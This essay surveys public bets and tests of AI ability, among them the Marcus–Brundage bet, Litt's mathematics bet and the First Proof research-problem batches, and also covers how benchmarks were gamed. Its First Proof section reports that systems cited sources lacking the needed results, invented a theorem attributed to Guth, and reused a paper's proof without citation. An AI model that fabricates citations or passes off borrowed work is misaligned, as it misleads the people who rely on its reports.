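Marcus and Brundage dropped every task that required physical action. This removed cooking from the 2022 list and half of the 14 items from Marcus's 2024 list, *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, including driving off-road, cleaning houses and babysitting. They did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

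Some of the remaining tasks became harder. AI must now get a film's jokes and avoid spoilers as well as explain what is going on, which was all the 2022 version required. The pass mark rose from three tasks in five to eight in ten, and the deadline is two years earlier. One task became easier because "biographies" was changed to "brief biographies".

The most important addition was the three prize-caliber tasks. In 2024, Marcus had listed them as counterexamples to Musk's claim that AI would soon be smarter than any human. They were fair counterexamples because that claim included the best humans. The new bet uses them to test whether AI is general, which is a different question. In the comments on Marcus and Brundage's announcement, one reader objected that completing them would show far more than AGI and told Marcus, "You probably got a good deal there".

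Marcus had defended high standards before. In 2023 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. In *No Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus accused him of lowering the bar. He argued that people expect a calculator to be right every time, not just more often than an untrained person, and noted that two of his 2022 tasks had already required expertise. This is a good defense of the code and proof tasks but a weaker one of the prize tasks, since few expert writers ever produce a Pulitzer-caliber book and hardly any of them could also make a Nobel-caliber discovery.

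### Two amendments

After publishing the bet, Marcus and Brundage clarified that the biographies and obituaries must match those in *The New York Times* in length and quality. The judges can therefore compare them with the newspaper's own, but they still have to decide what counts as equal quality.

They made a bigger change to the proof task after Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, objected to it. The original task covered "arbitrary" proofs. A proof often relies on earlier results, and if nobody has translated those, a program might have to work through thousands of pages before starting on the proof itself. Litt has since conceded a bet on AI mathematics, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

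Under the new version, which Litt discussed with Ernest Davis, the proofs may rely only on results that are already in libraries of checked mathematics or that can be reached from those libraries in a limited number of extra pages. The published text gives that limit as "N [TBA]", so the two sides still have to choose a number. The program must translate 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without failing on any of them.

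The papers may be easier, but a perfect score is hard to get. A program that succeeds on 95% of such papers has only a 36% chance of translating all 20, and one that succeeds on 99% has an 82% chance. Retries should help, because the program can use the software to check whether its proof is valid. A person has to check whether the program translated the original theorem faithfully, because the software can't.

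### Where the ten tasks stand

The judges have not ruled on any of the tasks, so every rating here is an estimate of how a fair panel would rule in December 2026.

AI can probably do the novel task now. Current models can take in a whole novel at once, and the judges could prevent cheating by choosing one published that week. Forecasters already considered the task easy in April 2025, when Manifold's market *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* stood at 96%, and models have improved greatly since.

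The proof task is probably met too. In 2026, AI systems wrote computer-checked proofs of new research results, which is generally harder than translating a proof that a mathematician has already written. The main doubt is whether a system could get 20 out of 20.

The legal task probably counts as met because its most specific requirement, that the cited cases exist, is the easiest to check. A program can look up every case cited in the brief in a database and remove any that do not exist, and ten person-weeks, the time allowed, would be enough to build it. A commenter worried that one good brief might be a fluke, but the judges can ask for several.

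Whether AI has met the video game task is disputed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in November when it could use OpenAI's memory features, and those games closely match the requirement to solve original puzzles in an unfamiliar world. But they are simple, turn-based grid games, and the bet covers "almost any new video game", which would include fast three-dimensional ones.

The film task is also disputed. A model that can discuss a new novel should be able to discuss a new film's characters and their motives, but the task also requires it to know when to laugh and to avoid making things up. When a reader pointed out that some questions about films have no agreed answer, one of the bettors replied that "hard to say", followed by arguments on each side, could be a great answer.

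Obituaries are hard to rate because they must be engaging as well as accurate. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a writer asked Claude Opus 4.5 to analyze some data and write an article about the results. The draft looked fine at first but had so many stylistic and factual problems that the writer would rather have started over. That model is several versions old, and an obituary is shorter and more formulaic than such an article. A panel might reasonably agree that today's best models are accurate enough but disagree about whether their prose is engaging.

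Whether AI passes the code task depends on how strictly the judges read "bug-free". Coding agents now write programs much longer than the task requires. But if a programmer leaves an average of one undetected bug per 10,000 lines, scattered at random, only about 37% of programs of that length will have none. Few human teams could meet this standard reliably. The required difficulty is also unclear. Another commenter pointed out that an operating system is much harder to write than a blogging site of the same length. In the Epoch AI article, Claude Code built a working web interface for an economic model, but factual errors and missing parts made it unusable. The writer gave AI a 50% chance of building it correctly on the first try by late 2027.

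The scientific discovery task is disputed mainly because of mathematics. Researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and AI has produced other major proofs with very little human help. Since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, the judges would have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery. They would also have to decide whether solving a famous problem shifts a paradigm or only completes an existing one.

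The book and screenplay tasks look unmet. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, checks one forecaster's predictions for the year. One prediction was that AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of excellent play, or into a visual novel better than a well-regarded existing one. The post concludes that this had clearly not happened, although several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July. If AI can't yet write a very good visual novel on its own, a Pulitzer-caliber book is probably further off.

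On these ratings, three tasks are probably met, five are disputed and two are unmet. If the judges ruled today, Brundage would need them to count all five disputed tasks as met to win the bet.

### Why the prizes decide the bet

Brundage wins the bet only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of the tasks are tied to prizes and call for a book, a screenplay and a discovery, so AI must succeed at one or more of these even if it completes the other seven.

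If the seven other tasks were certain to succeed and the three prize tasks were independent, each with probability q of success, Brundage's chance of winning would be 1 − (1 − q)³. That reaches the 91% his odds required only when q is about 55%. Under these assumptions, he had to think that each prize task was more likely than not to succeed within three years. If the prize tasks tend to succeed or fail together, or if any of the other seven is in doubt, q has to be higher.

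The same three tasks will be the hardest to judge. The Pulitzer and the Oscar go to a few works a year, and juries often disagree about which deserve them. Oscar voters can watch the finished film, with its actors and music, while the bet's judges may have only a script. Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery matters, but the bet's judges will have only months.

One commenter suggested a blind test for the writing tasks. Judges would read unfamiliar books or screenplays, some by AI and some by award-winning people, and AI would pass if the judges placed one of its works among the winners. This would stop judges from marking a work down because a machine wrote it. But it would have the same problem as Scott Alexander's image bet, where one good picture in ten was enough. With $1 million of computing, a developer could generate thousands of screenplays and submit the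 best.

The terms don't specify who may choose that screenplay. They allow ten person-weeks of work on each task but require "little or no human involvement" in the writing. A person who spends ten weeks reading drafts and picking one has arguably done an editor's job. If the model chooses, the submission is much better evidence of its ability, because recognizing an excellent screenplay is a large part of being able to write one.

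### Statements and forecasts

Neither man appears to have said publicly in 2026 how he thinks the bet is going, though Marcus has said a lot about AI in general. In April he called Claude Code "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM", according to YesPress' online profile *Gary Marcus*. The same month he published an article titled "9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)", listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page.

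In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on November 13, Marcus (2026) wrote that AI systems "remain poor at following instructions" and that his warnings about their reliability seemed to be holding up. He admitted to one mistake, saying that high valuations of AI companies had lasted much longer than he expected. The post hardly discusses what the newest models can do, so it gives little idea of how he would rate them on the ten tasks.

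The available forecasts for the bet are old. In early January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, far below the 91% he needed to break even. In September 2025, a related market listed on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave a 28% chance that an AI would solve more than four of the tasks during 2025.

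The Metaculus page also showed a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's five 2022 tasks before 2030. That would have been enough for Musk to win the first bet, provided a single system did them all, a condition Marcus spelled out in 2024. AI has probably met two of the five, and it has three more years to understand a film, write a bug-free program or cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk may have passed up a winning bet in 2022, though he was wise to ignore the $10 million offer.

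## Research mathematics: Daniel Litt's bet and the First Proof tests

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, the mathematician whose objection changed the proof task in Marcus and Brundage's bet, made his own bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. They bet on whether AI could write papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, by 2030. The bet came out of a discussion that followed Litt's social media posts mocking predictions about AI, in which he joked that it would soon smell flowers for people.

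Litt mainly doubted that progress would be fast. He told Be Giant that he had expected models to do high-quality research within a couple of decades, while Besiroglu expected it sooner. Litt thought AI would probably help with an *Annals* paper by 2030 but was unlikely to write one by itself. He offered 3-to-1 odds, staking $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so Besiroglu would break even on average if he had a 25% chance of winning.

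### Three accounts of the terms

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) makes a useful point about such disputes. *Mathematics in the age of AI* treats the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template with blanks for the cost, the amount of human supervision, the field and the success rate. People who fill in the blanks differently can all be right. Litt and Besiroglu filled in most of them, but their published accounts don't quite agree:

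| | Besiroglu, March 2025 | Litt, February 2026 | Litt, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | *Annals* papers of 2025 | The "best few papers" of 2025 | *Annals* papers of 2025 |
| Field | Number theory | Not stated | Number theory |
| Cost limit | $100,000 of computing per paper | Comparable to human experts | Not stated |
| Deadline | March 2030 | By 2030 | By 2030 |

The first column comes from the prediction market that Besiroglu (2025) set up for the bet, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. All three accounts require the AI to work autonomously and make Litt the judge. They differ most in the standard. A trader on the market's page said the *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so matching the best few papers of 2025 would be much harder than matching a typical *Annals* paper. The two cost limits are closer than they look, because the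 $100,000 was a rough estimate of the cost of having a top mathematician produce an *Annals*-quality paper.

In comments on the same page, Litt said that one paper would not normally be enough. He saw the bet as a proxy for whether the best models had an "absolute advantage" over top mathematicians, so the models had to be able to repeat the feat. He made an exception for a spectacular result, such as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

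Litt was judging his own bet, as Caplan did with his exams, but he promised to favor Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear. He gave the example of models writing great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others.

### Why Litt conceded

After several models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Litt told Epoch AI that he thought the hardest problems they could solve were about what a strong high school student could manage in a couple of hours. In his view, they could draw on an enormous amount of knowledge but could not do any task that takes a person six months. In algebraic geometry, one of his own fields, they mostly looked for a proof in the literature and perhaps added a step or two. He did not think mathematics was special, so he would not be surprised to see good mathematical research soon after models began completing six-month software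 projects.

By February 2026, Litt expected to lose the bet. In a statement excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he wrote that he had misjudged even the models that already existed. He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had solved ten open questions. No AI paper had yet met the bet's condition, but he expected one to very soon.

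Litt told Be Giant that he had been wrong about how models would do mathematics, as well as about the date. He had expected them to work in a more human way, so that a system able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. "That is definitely not true," he said. The models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do.

Litt had also reasoned that a person who knew as much as the models did would almost certainly be doing very good mathematics. The models weren't, so he concluded that they had to be missing some abilities. Developers then supplied some of these far more easily than he expected, and others turned out to be unnecessary. Litt thinks the models still lack many of the skills people use, but can make up for it because they are so superhuman in other ways.

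Chess programs had done something similar when they searched millions of positions instead of developing a master's intuition. But Litt pointed this out himself, within eighteen months of making the bet. His explanation also limits what his loss shows, because he had wanted to know whether AI would surpass top mathematicians in general, and a machine that writes excellent papers of a few kinds could win the bet without doing that. He also conceded early, based on a forecast that AI would meet the bet's condition, so the condition was never tested.

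### A test set by working mathematicians

Litt was one judge with one standard, but a group of eleven mathematicians, not all of them skeptics, had meanwhile started a more systematic test called First Proof. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI was already useful for searching the literature, checking manuscripts and writing code. They wanted to know whether it could solve research problems without an expert guiding it, which they could not learn from contest questions or company announcements.

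To avoid contamination, the organizers used ten questions from their own research that they had solved but never posted online or presented in a talk. Most were lemmas, intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem, with proofs of about five pages or less. In February 2026 they published the questions with encrypted copies of the answers, so that they could commit to the answers without revealing them. They released the readable answers about a week later.

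The organizers had first tried about 20 questions on leading public models to find the limit of what the models could solve. This made the test informative, but it also means the scores don't show how often AI can prove a typical lemma. The organizers also noted that they were testing only the last stage of research, when the question is already clear. Much of the important work in mathematics is finding the right question and developing the concepts needed to answer it.

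### February: eight solutions, with unknown help

Anyone could attempt the first batch of ten problems, using any system and any amount of human help. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that an OpenAI model appeared to solve five and Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia about six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs. Together the two companies solved perhaps eight, at least in part. The best public models had solved two in the organizers' own trials, and everyone else who tried during the week added only one more. Litt said the results were better than he had expected.

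The result had several problems. The most basic was that outsiders could not tell how much of the work the models had done alone. Google said that its system had no human help at all. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) was open about how messy its own process had been:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising.
- They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented on them.
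- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.
- The model was still in training, and solved more problems as the training went on.

The proofs were also extremely hard to check. OpenAI first believed it had solved a sixth problem, then withdrew the claim after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis. The models would cite a real theorem but overstate it, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Litt complained that they had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with the eight solutions. Nobody officially graded the entries, and the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* gives the combined total as "at least six", not eight.

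No one could explain why the companies did so much better than the public. They may have had stronger unreleased models, better harnesses or undisclosed help from mathematicians, and the test could not distinguish between these.

### June: the organizers run the test

For the second batch, the organizers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the new rules. Each entry had to be a program that used only publicly available models. It received ten problems and had 24 hours to work on them without further human input. The organizers would publish its code, its logs and everything it wrote. OpenAI and three academic teams agreed to these terms.

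Other mathematicians contributed the problems, with proofs of up to eight pages, and recorded in advance how new the argument was and how hard they thought the problem was. Several leading models tried each candidate problem for up to 30 minutes, under terms that prevented the companies from keeping the text. The models solved none of the ten problems that the organizers chose.

Thirty experts then met at Harvard to grade the solutions, which were labeled with animal names so that the experts couldn't tell which system had written them. At least two experts read each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, which meant that a reviewer would trust a competent mathematician to fix any error without a second check. A correct proof passed no matter how badly it was written or referenced.

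The next table also includes the October results:

| Batch | System | Main AI model | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| June | Moonshot (UCLA) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June | Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 9 | $1,888 |
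| October | GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | – |
| October | Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | About $2,000 |

In June the four systems together solved seven problems. ProofCouncil might have solved a seventh on its own, but OpenAI's servers returned errors until its time ran out. Some scores were also close calls, and Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil six or seven and ChatGPT four or five.

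The referees' reports are more informative about the systems than the totals are. One problem involves a set of coins, each assigned a weight, that all land heads with the same probability p. The weights add up to 1, and the score is the total weight of the coins that land heads. The task is to find every value of p for which the chance of scoring at least p is at least p, whatever the weights are. With two coins of equal weight and p = 0.6, the score reaches 0.6 only if both land heads. That happens 36% of the time, so 0.6 is not one of the values.

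The two mathematicians who contributed this problem had proved the statement only for extremely small p, up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil missed their central idea but passed. It ruled out every value above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1, and proved the statement for some other values, including a family that appeared to be new. UCLA's system and ChatGPT both claimed to prove the statement for all p up to 1/3, which is probably the right answer, but the referees rejected both proofs because UCLA's used a false lemma and ChatGPT's cited sources that did not contain what it needed. A test that graded only final answers might have ranked these two above ProofCouncil.

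ChatGPT made a worse error on a geometry problem from Larry Guth of MIT by inventing a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to one of Guth's papers and deduced the result from it. No system made substantial progress on that problem.

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. All four systems solved a topology problem that had taken its authors a few hours, but two also solved one that came out of four or five months of serious work by two mathematicians. Guth had spent a third of his working time on his problem for about two weeks.

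Richard Schwartz of Brown University set a variant of a problem he had spent about four years on, and wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. Two of them reused even the paper's labels without citing it. The organizers said a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's version at once if a person had submitted it. The systems were more original elsewhere. ProofCouncil solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees and gave a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human proof.

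The June batch largely fixed the problems of unknown human help and unreliable grading. It did not explain the gap between private and public models, because it excluded private models. Google, which had the highest score in February, did not enter.

### October: a penalty for wrong proofs

The June referees had spent much of their time on long, confidently written proofs that were wrong. For the third batch, the organizers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no solution. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a problem with no submission scored 0, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so missing citations were visible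 even when a proof was correct. The length limit for the human proofs rose to 12 pages.

First Proof (2026) announced the results on October 14. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, and ProofCouncil solved nine. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. Even ProofCouncil got negative average scores for exposition on a third of its solutions.

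Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. MerLean solved four, but which of the two did better depends on how much a wrong proof burdens its reader. MerLean was built on Astra but did worse than Astra alone, so a harness can make results worse. ProofCouncil's harness produced two more solutions than Astra's seven, but those two cost about $926 each, compared with about $5 each for Astra's.

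Humanize, the only entry built on a model that anyone can download, made major errors in every solution. The referees judged it generally less capable than the best commercial model of December 2025. February's gap between companies and the public has therefore returned in another form, because the public can now pay to use a model that solves seven of ten problems but cannot yet run one of that quality independently.

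### Why the batches don't form a trend

It is tempting to read the best scores of about six, six and nine as a trend, or to add up the results and say that AI has solved about 25 of 30 research problems. The batches differ too much for either:

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Models allowed | Any | Public only | Public only |
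| Human help | Unverified | None | None |
| Who graded | Online discussion | 30 referees | 30 referees |
| Penalty for a wrong proof | No | No | Yes |
| Solved by at least one system | About 8 | 7 | 10 |

The problems also came from different people and fields, and each batch had only ten. First Proof reports that OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems in October than in June, though ProofCouncil's figure seems to count the problem it lost to server errors. A system with a 60% chance of solving any problem in either batch would, by luck alone, solve at least two more in the second batch about a quarter of the time.

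The October systems' results under stricter conditions are better evidence of progress. Astra got no human help and one attempt per problem, and the problems' human proofs could be more than twice as long as those in February. It still solved more than OpenAI's private model had solved with help. Luck could explain part of that, but OpenAI's models had very likely improved.

### Open problems and the Riemann hypothesis

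Every First Proof problem had a known solution of limited length. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, most of them obtained with a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of these and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6% of them. The paper very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

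These results fit Litt's explanation well. A system that fails on most problems can still produce hundreds of new theorems if it is cheap to run and tries thousands of problems. The 6% isn't comparable with Astra's 70% in First Proof, because people had already solved all the First Proof problems, while some of the 4,000 may be far too hard for anyone to solve.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how precisely a formula can predict the number of primes up to a given size. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on the same day Alpöge and a colleague announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

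The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after volunteers had established four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. What it proves is exactly that statement.
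4. Several independently written checking programs accept the proof.

February's entrants had given referees many proofs that were hard to check, and Lean removes that difficulty for problems that people can state precisely enough. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that journal referees no longer check whether proofs are correct for such problems. Its author had attempted a proof of another result and found the gap in it only by translating it into Lean. But some questions don't have a single formal statement to check. One of the June problems asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, and the referees had to judge whether each answer was natural.

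Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that a checked proof also doesn't show how it was found. In an account quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had Claude combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and guided it to the right setting for the full problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and came up with dozens of steps that amazed him. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes this as months of repeated work guided by an expert, in contrast to OpenAI's single prompts.

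The proof would not have won Besiroglu the bet, because Litt's exception was for an autonomous proof and Alpöge had given Claude the kind of guidance that the bet ruled out. There is also no published figure to compare with the $100,000 limit. A skeptic who doubts only that AI can do great mathematics alone can still hold that view, but it now depends on how much Alpöge's guidance mattered.

The proof is much harder to reconcile with a general expectation of slow progress. A week earlier, Metaculus forecasters had expected a solution around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. The proof is also evidence against a common objection to AI's earlier successes: that the companies might be choosing whichever famous problems happened to suit their models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for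 decades before anyone knew whether it would be easy for AI.

None of these results tests whether a model can invent concepts or find the right questions, a part of research that First Proof set aside at the start. In February, Litt asked whether a language model could invent something like the scheme, a foundational concept in modern algebraic geometry, or even ask the right question. He called this a very high bar but saw no mystical reason why a model could never reach it. Nobody has yet turned his question into a challenge with a pass mark, and in June the First Proof organizers wrote that they had no concrete proposal for doing so.

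## How the cases compare: what was settled, gamed and redefined

Litt conceded his bet before any AI paper had met its condition. As the table shows, few other skeptics conceded so readily, and some had no reason to.

| Case | Who wrote the terms | Items hidden | Judge | Result on the terms | Did the skeptic change the underlying claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's chess bet, 1968 | Both sides | Live games | Match score | Levy won in 1978 | Hardly; he still backed Kasparov in 1996 |
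| Kapor–Kurzweil, 2002 | Both sides | Live conversation | Three judges and a committee | Open until 2029 | – |
| Winograd schemas, 2011 | Skeptics | In the contest only | Answer key | No program passed in 2016; a model reached 90% on the published schemas in 2019 | Partly: they gave up the test but kept the doubt |
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | Chollet | Yes | Exact match | o3 passed 85% in 2024, outside the prize rules | Partly: he accepted that o3 adapts to new tasks |
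| ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize | Yes | Automatic scoring | Best scores 95.8% and 100%, the second with OpenAI's memory features | Partly: Chollet expects AGI sooner |
| Alexander–Vitor, 2022 | Both sides | No | Alexander and Gwern | Alexander won in 2025 | Slightly: Vitor had been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot" |
| Caplan–Barnett exams, 2023 | Both sides | Not guaranteed | Caplan, with appeal to Tabarrok | Unsettled; Caplan expects to lose | Yes on AI's abilities, no on the economy |
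| Bets on economic growth | Both sides | Public statistics | Official data or Caplan | Open | – |
| Marcus's offers to Musk, deBoer's to Alexander | The skeptic | – | – | Never agreed | No |
| Marcus–Brundage, 2024 | Both sides | For some tasks | Agreed panel | Open until the end of 2027 | No |
| Litt–Besiroglu, 2025 | Both sides | No fixed items | Litt | Litt conceded in 2026 | Yes |
| First Proof, 2026 | Mathematicians, not all skeptics | Yes | Referees, from June | AI solved about 8, 7 and 10 of ten problems | No shared claim |

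Caplan and Litt changed their minds the most. Aaronson's *On overexcitable children* quotes Caplan's explanation, "when the answers change, I change my mind." Both men were experts in the subject of the test and could judge the machine's work themselves, which may explain why they changed their minds. But unlike Chollet and Marcus, neither had a theory of what AI must contain, so conceding may have been easier for them. Two people are too few to tell whether expertise or the lack of a theory is the right explanation.

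### How people gamed the tests

People have made AI look better on these tests in five main ways, some of which the rules allowed:

- They trained on similar items. Researchers used WinoGrande to prepare models for the Winograd schemas, and ARC contestants generated large numbers of practice puzzles.
- They counted the best of many attempts. Alexander's bet allowed ten images per prompt, and OpenAI chose among several proofs for some of the February First Proof problems.
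- They built a harness for the test, as researchers at Duke University did for ARC-AGI-3.
- They gave the system help that outsiders could not measure, as in February's First Proof.
- They announced victory early, as the University of Reading did with Eugene Goostman and Alexander did in 2022.

Skeptics have announced victory early too, as Chollet and his colleagues did two weeks before o3's result.

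*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes two cases that were harder for outsiders to detect. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" because the team used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and then advertised o3's score on it. The company that built the benchmark kept the funding secret until o3's announcement and had only a verbal promise that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the promise, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

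In most of these cases, a cleaner result came later: GPT-3 on the Winograd schemas without fine-tuning, GPT-4o with one image per prompt, GPT-6 Astra on First Proof without human help, and GPT-4.5 in a controlled version of Goostman's five-minute test. Gaming therefore seems mostly to have brought results forward by months or years. This may be less true of other tests, because AI eventually beat most of the ones here.

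### Tests that mislead without any gaming

A test can also be poor evidence when everybody behaves well. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 conference papers, used a language model to help narrow them down, and had 29 experts review the 445 that remained. Besides finding that only about half offered evidence of construct validity, they found that:

- 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure.
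- 32.4% compared the results with a human baseline.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

These figures involve some judgment. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately well.

The skeptics' tests often compare well with this record on definitions and human baselines. Chollet wrote a formal definition of intelligence, and the Winograd organizers tested their questions on volunteers. The smaller challenges are statistically weaker, because luck can greatly affect the result when a test has only five prompts or ten problems.

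Tests for one missing ability have a different weakness, which is that they may measure general progress instead. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning tests and knowledge tests measured different things, a model's rank on one reasoning test should predict its rank on another reasoning test better than its rank on a knowledge test. Often it did not. The abilities may improve together in language models, or the tests may not separate them. Either way, models may pass a skeptic's test for one ability as they improve at everything else.

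### Examples with no agreed terms

Critics more often publish a question that a model gets wrong, with no pass mark or deadline. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay in The Economist, describes asking GPT-3 absurd questions, such as when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. GPT-3 gave confident nonsense, and Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who had warned the Winograd organizers about brute force, concluded that there were "no concepts" behind its answers.

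*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* replied that GPT-3 could flag a nonsensical question if the prompt gave it that option. The failure therefore depended partly on the prompt, although a person would not need the hint. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum tried some of the questions on GPT-4, which got them right, according to *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*.

In a 2023 interview, Hofstadter said that AI might soon be as far beyond people as people are beyond cockroaches, and called the thought "terrifying". The Decoder (2023), in *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI*, reports that he attributed his fear to a long series of achievements such as chess, Go and translation, not to his own questions. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* adds that he had voiced such worries in private since at least 2014, so his published examples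 had made him sound more confident than he was.

LeCun's best-known example, from a podcast in January 2022, was that a phone on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". By 2023, OpenAI's models could answer such questions, so his prediction about this example was wrong. LeCun has continued to argue that language models lack an adequate model of the physical world. He can reasonably hold that view, since describing what happens to a phone is much easier than controlling a robot's hand.

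Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, took a more systematic approach. His group's *PlanBench* (2022) tests whether a model can plan, for instance how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The paper described language models as "pretty ineffective" at such reasoning "as of right now" and offered the benchmark as a way to track progress.

The group also used disguised versions of the block puzzles, with the same logic but different words for the objects and actions. Before o1, the best model had solved 62.6% of the ordinary puzzles, as *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) gives o1-preview's scores on 600 puzzles of each kind:

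| Version | Earlier language models | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 62.6% at best | 97.8% |
| Disguised words | A few percent | 52.8% |
| Random words | 0% | 37.3% |

Kambhampati's group acknowledged the improvement, but added 110 harder puzzles, on which o1's accuracy soon fell. The group also called o1 a "large reasoning model" and still said that LLMs can't plan. Chollet made a similar distinction after o3.

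The results support part of the group's original doubt, because a system that relied only on logic would do equally well whatever words the puzzle used. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every disguised puzzle in about a quarter of a second, while o1-preview took almost two minutes on average for the random-word version. But a model that solves over a third of the puzzles in random words is doing some planning.

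### Apple's puzzle study

In June 2025, Apple researchers published the most widely discussed example of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four types of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles but failed almost completely beyond a certain size. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that size, and did no better when the prompt gave them the solution method.

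*A knockout blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, concluded that models have only a remote chance of reaching AGI if they fail a puzzle that AI solved in 1957. It conceded that many people also fail the eight-disk version, but said this is why people invented computers.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply mostly written by Claude, raised three objections:

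- Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people share a small boat, were impossible. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs.
- Long Tower of Hanoi solutions might exceed the amount of text a model can produce.
- Models could write a short program that solved the puzzle with 15 disks.

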